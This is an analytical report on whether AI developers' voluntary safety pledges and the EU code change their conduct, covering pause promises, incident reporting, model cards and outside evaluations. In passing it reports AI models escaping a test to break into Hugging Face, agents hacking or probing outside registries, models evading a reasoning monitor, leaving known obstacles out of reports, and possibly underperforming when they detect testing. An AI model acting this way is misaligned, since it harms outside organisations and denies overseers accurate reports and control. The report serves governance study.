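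Anthropic's promise is weaker in the new version of its policy than in the old one, as anyone can check by comparing the two. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds a caveat about the institute's campaigning, but it hardly matters on this question because the change is visible in the policy itself.

The finding groups together quite different changes. One reviewer said Anthropic had moved to "consideration" of a pause, depending on what its competitors do, but this understates Anthropic's commitment, because it still promises to delay in two situations. OpenAI kept its requirements but added an escape clause that it can use only after meeting several conditions.

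It also matters who decides whether to stop. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their internal safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they need explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. On paper, this is the strongest check at the three companies, although a determined board could still approve almost anything.

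### Is it reasonable to refuse to pause alone?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that the company saw little point in binding itself alone while its rivals pressed ahead. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulation.

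This argument may well be correct, but it could equally have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite having many competitors.

It also reflects badly on the Seoul commitments, because companies that trusted each other's signatures would have had less need for clauses about careless competitors. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral had all made the same promise to stop, so on paper Anthropic would not have been pausing alone. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, which explains some of the worry. A rival could also set absurdly high thresholds and still keep its word.

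The other defence is that the new policy adds duties. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself against them. By April 2026 it had met two of those goals, including one to launch research projects on unusually strong security. If it goes ahead even though AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it has to explain why and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

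Outside experts are required to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's models did not meet that test in February 2026, though the company was already running trial reviews. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewer. The old policy already included an annual outside check on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, so that check should not count as compensation for the lost promise.

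These additions are useful, but nearly all of them only require Anthropic to disclose information, so they don't replace the promise it gave up about what it would do. Reporting that a model is dangerous might shame the company into stopping or persuade a government to step in, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop.

### Cases where companies held back

OpenAI came closest to a real test of this promise in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI slowed its work in response. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, this included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the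 stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI paused its largest training run and required new monitoring for its most capable runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. OpenAI presented these measures as its own decision. They are the best evidence that a signatory will accept a real burden when a model nears a threshold.

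OpenAI's action deserves limited weight for two reasons. It came after a serious failure, and OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as models began to reach the framework's highest thresholds. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market.

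Anthropic also held back a model, Mythos, which it judged too dangerous for an unrestricted release. Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. None of the four danger thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about hacking, so the policy did not require the company to hold the model back. Mistral and Z.ai, which have no published thresholds, also delayed releasing model weights in 2026. Companies evidently sometimes hold models back for safety reasons, but they don't seem to do so because of a written promise to stop.

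Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, in June 2026. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, known as Sol. That model went on general release on 9 July, according to the Center's *AISN #77*. Neither delay is evidence that a company kept its promise, because the government imposed both, and Anthropic had already decided that Fable 5 was safe enough to release.

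### Did any non-signatory make the same promise?

DeepSeek and Alibaba made no comparable promise, since they have no safety framework and the Chinese commitments have no clause about stopping. Their record therefore can't show whether signing makes a company more likely to stop.

It is more useful to compare the signatories with themselves before they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits on dangerous models in 2023, before the Seoul commitments existed, so the commitments can't have caused those limits. Signing also did not prevent either company from weakening them later. Signing is more likely to have influenced Meta, which first promised to stop developing critical models in the framework it published a week before the Seoul deadline. By June 2026, sixteen months later, Meta had weakened that promise as well.

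## Does signing the EU code change more than the law already requires?

Signing the EU code seems to have changed what companies write more than what they do, and some of the same changes appeared at Meta, which refused to sign. All of these companies must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign, and the large American developers must also obey a Californian law with many similar requirements. Signing can therefore make little difference that outsiders can see.

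### What the law requires and what signing adds

The AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 53 applies to all these companies and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

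These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission could not enforce any of the duties for the first year.

Signing the code changes how a company shows it has met these duties. The table follows the European Commission's guidance for companies thinking of signing.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
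|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance | It follows the code | It reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for example by comparing them with the code |
| What the Commission does | It mainly checks whether the company follows the code | It may ask for information and access to models more often |
| If some measures are late | The AI Office assumes good faith soon after signing | The guidance offers no such leeway |

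A company that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for those chapters. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. An older copy of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. By September 2026, eight small organisations, none of them frontier developers, were no longer on it, and one had joined.

Meta thinks the code demands more than the law does. *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (Bloomberg Law, July 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission sees the code as a way for companies to meet duties they already have.

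If Kaplan is right, signing adds obligations beyond the law, and signatories should be doing things that Meta is not. But the Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed the code compare their own measures with it. If the AI Office insists on that, the code becomes the standard for everyone, and refusing to sign mostly means more paperwork.

### Three demanding measures in the safety chapter

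The safety chapter turns the Act's general duties into specific tasks. Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report on how it identified and analysed the risks, what safeguards it added and what outside evaluators found. It must update the report when the risks change and keep its safety records for at least ten years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies need not publish even a summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than others.

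The second measure covers serious incidents. The Act only requires companies to report them "without undue delay". The code adds deadlines, such as the two-day limit for incidents involving critical infrastructure, and requires signatories to keep updating their reports and store them for at least five years.

The most unusual measure requires signatories to forecast when their models will reach new levels of risk. A signatory must divide each severe risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached. It must then estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, and explain its assumptions and methods. The tiers also need a safety margin, because tests can miss a model's abilities and safeguards can fail. Few companies would publish such a forecast unprompted, so looking for these forecasts is a good way to test whether signing has an effect.

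### What companies already did before the code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best baseline. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published it the day after the code came out. The researchers searched documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, for passages relevant to each safety measure in the code's third draft. These documents included safety frameworks and model reports.

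For most of the code's measures, documents from at least five companies contained relevant passages. Much of the code therefore described things that some developers already said they did. The search included Meta's documents.

The mapping doesn't show that most companies already complied. Five companies is less than half of "more than a dozen", and a vague sentence could count as relevant. The mapping did not assess compliance or cover the code's final text. Stelling and colleagues list the measures for which they found fewer than three relevant quotes, so parts of the draft had little precedent.

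In the same year, SaferAI gave companies low grades for how they defined acceptable risk and for internal audit, and these grades better indicate where the companies had most to change. The code requires signatories to justify their limits on risk, express them in measurable tiers and assign someone to provide assurance that the company is managing its risks. If signing has had an effect, frameworks should have improved most in these areas since July 2025.

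### What xAI did after signing one chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) pointed out that companies that decline the code give up the legal certainty it offers. xAI was evidently willing to give that up on copyright and transparency. It called the copyright rules overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to CryptoRank.

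xAI's later safety framework clearly draws on the chapter of the EU code that it signed. The framework (xAI, 2026) cites the chapter in footnotes and covers the same four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk using the code's five steps, in the same order. xAI also says it will go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is the code's central rule.

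This is the clearest sign that the code has affected a company's published policy. Harmful manipulation is an especially strong example because California's law does not list it among the catastrophic risks that companies must address.

But the framework gives outsiders little to check. xAI refers to "risk tiers" when explaining how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but does not define them. It says it uses "a set of benchmarks" for hacking and loss of control, but does not name any. It also says its tests "may include" question sets, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. This list is much the same as the code's, and xAI does not say which of these tests it has run.

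The Future of Life Institute's D grade for xAI's framework applies to an earlier version, because the institute stopped collecting evidence four weeks before this one took effect. The new promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable sounds firmer than the thresholds the reviewers criticised, but xAI still decides what is acceptable.

### What Meta did after refusing

Meta replaced its safety framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. According to AGORA's copy of Meta's text, the old framework was in line with the Seoul commitments. The new one never mentions the EU code, but parts of it closely resemble the code.

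Meta's framework most resembles the code in its rules for review. The code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. Meta promises the same schedule, with the same two grounds for an earlier review. It also promises to assess both adequacy and adherence, and to explain every change in a log. Other companies review their frameworks annually too, but such a close match is hard to explain unless Meta's staff were working from the code or a document based on it.

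The table compares what xAI and Meta have published on six points in the safety chapter.

| Point in the safety chapter | xAI, June 2026 (signed) | Meta, April 2026 (declined) |
|---|---|---|
| Four named risks | Covers all four | Leaves out harmful manipulation |
| Measurable risk tiers | Mentions tiers without defining them | Gives some figures, several only as examples |
| Forecast of when models will pass the highest tier so far | None | None |
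| Proceed only if risks are acceptable | Yes | Yes, for models at the critical level |
| Yearly review of the framework | "Periodically" | At least every twelve months |
| Report on each new model | Will document its assessments | Promises a public report on each frontier release |

Meta comes out slightly ahead of xAI, mainly because it gives specific figures. On a test about biological weapons, Meta's model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attempts to get round its safeguards. In hacking, a model that solves fewer than 75% of the simple challenges in every category, with ten tries at each, counts as moderate risk or lower. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Meta leaves its thresholds undisclosed, and Meta does call some of these numbers illustrative. But an outsider can still argue that the 40% figure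 is far too low, which is impossible with xAI's benchmarks because they are unnamed.

Meta's new framework also shows that moving closer to the EU code can mean loosening a commitment. For models at the critical level, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". This weakened its Seoul-era promise but brought it closer to the code, which allows a company to continue once it has made the risks acceptable. Other changes made the framework stricter. Meta now takes action if a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the old test was mainly whether the model would "uniquely enable" one. It also added loss of control as a risk.

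So on paper, Meta changed at least as much as xAI. The Future of Life Institute's scores also don't suggest that refusing the code made Meta fall behind. Meta gained on the full signatories between the last two editions, though probably in part because it answered the survey.

### What the full signatories have shown

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI, a full signatory, explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the code. This was about a year after the code came out and days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The timing suggests that OpenAI was thinking about enforcement at least as much as about its signature.

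A company's existing work can fit a code without the code having changed it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes an OpenAI blog post that presented testing before release, system cards, a network of outside red-teamers and a public specification of model behaviour as foundations of the company's governance. OpenAI had all four before the code existed.

Other full signatories offer no clearer evidence of an effect. Anthropic wrote its second safety framework to comply with California law and other rules. The code did not stop Anthropic from dropping its unconditional promise to pause, because each signatory sets and justifies its own limits on risk. Mistral has not made a framework public, though it may have given one to the AI Office.

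Non-signatories have to explain their measures to the same office, so if the code's main effect is on documents like these, only the Commission can measure it. The Commission could do this without revealing secrets, for example by publishing how many signatories forecast when they would reach the next risk tier and how many later revised that forecast.

OpenAI's policy on manipulation is one possible public test of the code's effect. The company stopped treating political manipulation as a risk that could block a release, and three months later the final code listed harmful manipulation among its four main risks. If OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework brings manipulation back, with limits that could delay a launch, that would be fairly good evidence that signing the code changed its policy.

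### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the main alternative to the EU code as an explanation for any improvement since then. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a report with each new frontier model. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. These rules apply whether or not a company has signed the EU code.

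xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and said in the introduction that it complied with that law. Someone who compared xAI's documents from before July 2025 with this one and credited the EU code for every improvement would be ignoring the company's own explanation.

Meta's framework shows many signs of the influence of California's SB 53. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure SB 53 uses, while the EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Meta also promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which SB 53 requires. Meta's whistleblowing rules refer to a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, a phrase from SB 53.

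Meta therefore seems to have drawn on both the Californian law and the EU code. It had good reason to use the code even without signing, since the Commission suggests that companies compare their own measures with the code's. Legal requirements could therefore explain Meta's use of the code as easily as the code's influence on the industry could. Either way, if Meta has borrowed from the code, comparing it with signatories will understate the code's effect.

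The EU code and California's SB 53 overlap so much that a company can write one document for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft that developers can adapt, draws mainly on the EU code's safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53 and METR's own comparison of company policies. A developer that used it might produce a framework that looks inspired by the EU code, even if the developer was mainly concerned with California's law.

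New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, adds similar duties, including reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't explain much of what companies had done by late 2026, except where they prepared for it early. From 2027, it will make the code's effect even harder to isolate, particularly on incident reporting.

The best evidence for an effect of the EU code would be a company doing something that the code requires and the American laws do not. Unlike those laws, the code requires companies to cover harmful manipulation and to forecast risk tiers. xAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, which Meta's does not, but it contains no forecast. One extra risk in one company's framework is a small effect, though probably a real one.

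### Has the Commission enforced the rules?

The Commission can now demand information, test models, restrict access to them, recall them and order a company to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

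The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that these covered how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

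One promised benefit of signing is more trust from the Commission. If the Commission does trust signatories more, it should ask non-signatories more questions. These safety requests don't show whether it does, because Virkkunen would not say which companies had received them. She said only that the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request.

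OpenAI and Anthropic later turned out to be among the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Both companies had signed the full code and were still investigated, though any company whose agents had hacked outsiders could expect questions.

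OpenAI's incident reporting is the closest thing to a public check on whether a signatory keeps the code's promises. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it filed no formal report on two other incidents. In one, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. In the other, they used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

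Independent security researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems case and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

This may not have broken the law or the code. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was interpreting "serious" narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents might not be. Still, a code that sets deadlines in days does little good if a signatory can decide that an incident doesn't count. In September the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, and a spokesman warned that it could recall models in extreme cases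 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. In the Hugging Face case, the models escaped during an internal test, and it is uncertain how far the Act's duties apply to a model in testing. The code is clearer, because signatories agree to judge whether risks are acceptable before they continue development as well as before release. If the Act does not cover such tests, that promise would be one of the few things signing adds to the law, but the Commission would probably struggle to enforce it.

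## Do signatories test and document new models more fully?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed all four Western codes, publish long reports on their new models and let outsiders test them before release. Other signatories do this less consistently. In 2025 Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least two weeks after releasing the model, and even OpenAI published none on GPT-4.1. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023, and again in Seoul in 2024, that they would publish reports on major new models.

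### The latest releases

A proper test would compare the newest flagship model from each of the eleven leading developers. The table has a full record only for OpenAI. For Anthropic, Google and xAI, it uses an older model (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Google has released Gemini 4). A company marked "Not checked" may still have published a thorough report.

| Developer | Seoul / EU code | Model | Date of report | Out on release day? | Severe risks covered | Outside test before release? |
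|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Yes | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Yes, UK AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic | Both | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Probably | Biological, cyber, automated AI research | Yes, METR |
| Google | Both | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
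| xAI | Seoul, EU safety chapter | Grok 4 | Last updated 20 August 2025 | Unclear | Malicious use, loss of control | Not checked |
| Mistral | Both | Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes, before the weights came out |
| Amazon | Both | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, Z.ai | Seoul only | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
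| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Neither | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The table's last row is empty, so it can't show whether signatories document their models better than companies that signed neither code. June 2026 evidence from the Future of Life Institute fills part of this gap. The institute graded companies' risk assessment on whether they test for dangerous abilities, how hard they try to draw those abilities out, whether they run trials to measure how much a model helps people do harm, and whether outsiders test the models or review the results.

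Two of the four companies that got an F, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments. The reviewers put OpenAI first for its broad set of tests and its variety of outside testers. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

OpenAI's latest report is a good example of what leading AI companies now publish. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), dated the same day, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), and how OpenAI uses the models internally.

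The card reports a lot of bad news. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models reached its Critical threshold for hacking and its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach High for AI self-improvement. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.

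A company using the card only as advertising would have left most of that out. OpenAI still released both models, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

### Late, thin and missing reports

The clearest lapse is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later it still hadn't published one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April.

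If Google's account is right, it finished testing on time but published its report late, which is a failure of disclosure. Outsiders, though, had only Google's word that the testing had happened. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for model reports, so Google could also argue that it eventually kept its promise.

The card omitted important information that Google planned to publish later. A detailed technical report would come only once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous abilities would come "at regular cadences". Before those reports came out, the public could already use what Google called its most advanced model for complex tasks, and someone could misuse it about as easily in a "preview" as after general release.

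Fortune reported that an AI governance expert criticised the card as meagre. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed, and safety experts criticised it too.

OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 was that the model was "not a frontier model", and it pointed to its reasoning models, such as o3. The White House commitments are narrow enough in scope that, on that reasoning, OpenAI probably did not break them.

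Reports can also omit versions of a model. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, but someone counting reports would still give OpenAI credit for that release. Fortune's article included a warning that fine-tuned versions, which a company has trained further for jobs such as coding or cybersecurity, can behave very differently from the original.

The case against xAI is harder to judge from its own document. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was "last updated" on 20 August, which could be when xAI first published the card or when it revised an earlier version. In the card, xAI cites its safety framework and covers malicious use and loss of control, so it eventually produced the kind of document it had promised in Seoul.

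### Has reporting improved since 2025?

Google's documentation of new models has become fuller. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) that it was giving more essential information than in previous cards. It also published a separate safety report on the model, where it explained how it had looked for ways the model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and admitted that its estimates of the possible harm were highly uncertain.

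Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February. Both cards are dated only by month, so they don't show whether the company has stopped publishing model cards late.

Anthropic now publishes corrections as well. It released the first version of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and added a list of changes two days later. Anthropic had fixed an error in a description of results, credited the Center for AI Safety's contribution to one evaluation and revised its account of some safeguards, among other changes. Most are small, but without such a list a company could quietly rewrite an evaluation after journalists had reported on it.

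It is hard to attribute much of this to the voluntary codes. A company that publishes a report on time in 2026 may just be complying with California's SB 53. Google published its better reports on Gemini 3 before that law took effect, but after the EU's legal duties for new models had begun. Bad press over Gemini 2.5 may also have contributed. The White House and Seoul commitments had been in place throughout and hadn't prevented the lapses of April 2025.

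### Who lets outsiders test a model before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic both test and document new models more fully. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found misaligned behaviour in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI included the finding in the model's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from the institute and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The institute also assessed how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra.

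An outside assessment can involve little independent testing. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

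METR worked unpaid and described the assessment as preliminary. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text for the system card. This is far better than no outside test, but a reader who sees "independently tested" in a table might assume that people with no ties to the developer spent months trying to break the model.

Companies also use their models internally before releasing them, and a report published on release day comes too late to warn anyone about that use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks of such use, which looked at AI agents inside frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but Meta had refused to sign the EU code. Mistral, which signed the EU code, did not take part. METR may not have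 asked Mistral, so this is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that the EU code determines which companies accept outside scrutiny.

A newer voluntary code, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, could have a more direct effect. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) mentioned that the company had signed the accord and announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was already using two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

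The timing is consistent with signing having had an effect, but METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, and Anthropic had made its own commitment to stronger outside assessment in September. The accord may have sped up outside review at Anthropic. A better test will be whether signatories that had never given outside evaluators access now do so.

### How far can a published evaluation be trusted?

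Part of the problem is that models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly to appear less dangerous. Mowshowitz raised this worry about GPT-6.2's scores on some biological tests, which had fallen slightly.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra (2026) also says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to know whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

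METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available check on how a company reasons from its evidence. The first examined Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a staff survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

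METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review's criticism seems to have improved the report.

The second review covered the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on whether a model might cause a catastrophe by acting on goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that the misbehaviour it knows about should cause little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without Anthropic having noticed. Finally, it relies on safeguards such as monitoring, but claims only that these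 are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned throughout.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk had been low as of July. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

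In effect, METR accepted the first layer of the argument and doubted the others. This is a concern because the first layer gets weaker every time Anthropic trains a more capable model. Examples missing from the public version also led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledged that their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and they did not change any conclusions after receiving its comments.

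In November METR published a third review, for which it had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

Greater access also came with more secrecy. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several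 plausible interpretations.

This arrangement falls well short of what Cotra had proposed a few weeks earlier. She wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions, partly so that a company can't get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Here, readers can't see the evidence that mattered most and have to trust METR's judgement of it, though METR's record of criticising Anthropic in public makes that easier.

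### The best-documented company shows the most faults

Few companies let an outside group publish this kind of review, and outsiders can't critique the reasoning in a risk report that a developer never publishes. Counting published faults would therefore make Anthropic look like one of the most careless developers.

Anthropic's August report added to that count. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had run 133 million contractor exchanges over 11 months without its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the August report also covers training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

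These are failures of conduct, and disclosing them doesn't excuse them. They show that a company can publish some of the industry's most detailed safety documents while an important safeguard is switched off. But Anthropic's report doesn't show whether its rivals have had similar failures.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained this openness in a way that has little to do with signing codes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his reply to a critic, in which he listed the company's extensive reports among the safety measures that had hurt it commercially. He described a long-standing strategy of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the industry. This is a flattering account of his own company, but if it is even roughly true, the link between signing and Anthropic's reports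 is mostly a selection effect, because the company would probably have published them without signing.

### Open-weight models need a separate comparison

Outsiders can't fully test a closed model without the company's help. For example, Anthropic released the model behind its 5.1 series in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release explains that Fable, the general version, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Customers who ask Fable a dangerous biology question may learn that the safeguards work. To learn what the model could do without them, they need access to Mythos or a report by someone who had it.

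Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it. The developer can't limit the testing to ten days or edit the results, and other researchers can repeat the work. If DeepSeek or Mistral doesn't publish a model report, outsiders can therefore still learn more about the model than they could if OpenAI didn't publish one.

Outsiders who download an open model still can't see what happened during its training, whether the company tested for anything before release, or how it uses its models internally. Most outside testing of open models happens after the weights are published, when it is too late to withdraw them. Other people can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, so developers should test what it can do after such fine-tuning.

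For open-weight developers, the most important evidence is what they did before releasing the weights, such as the outside testing Mistral arranged for Mistral Large 4.

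## Do signatories have fewer or less serious incidents?

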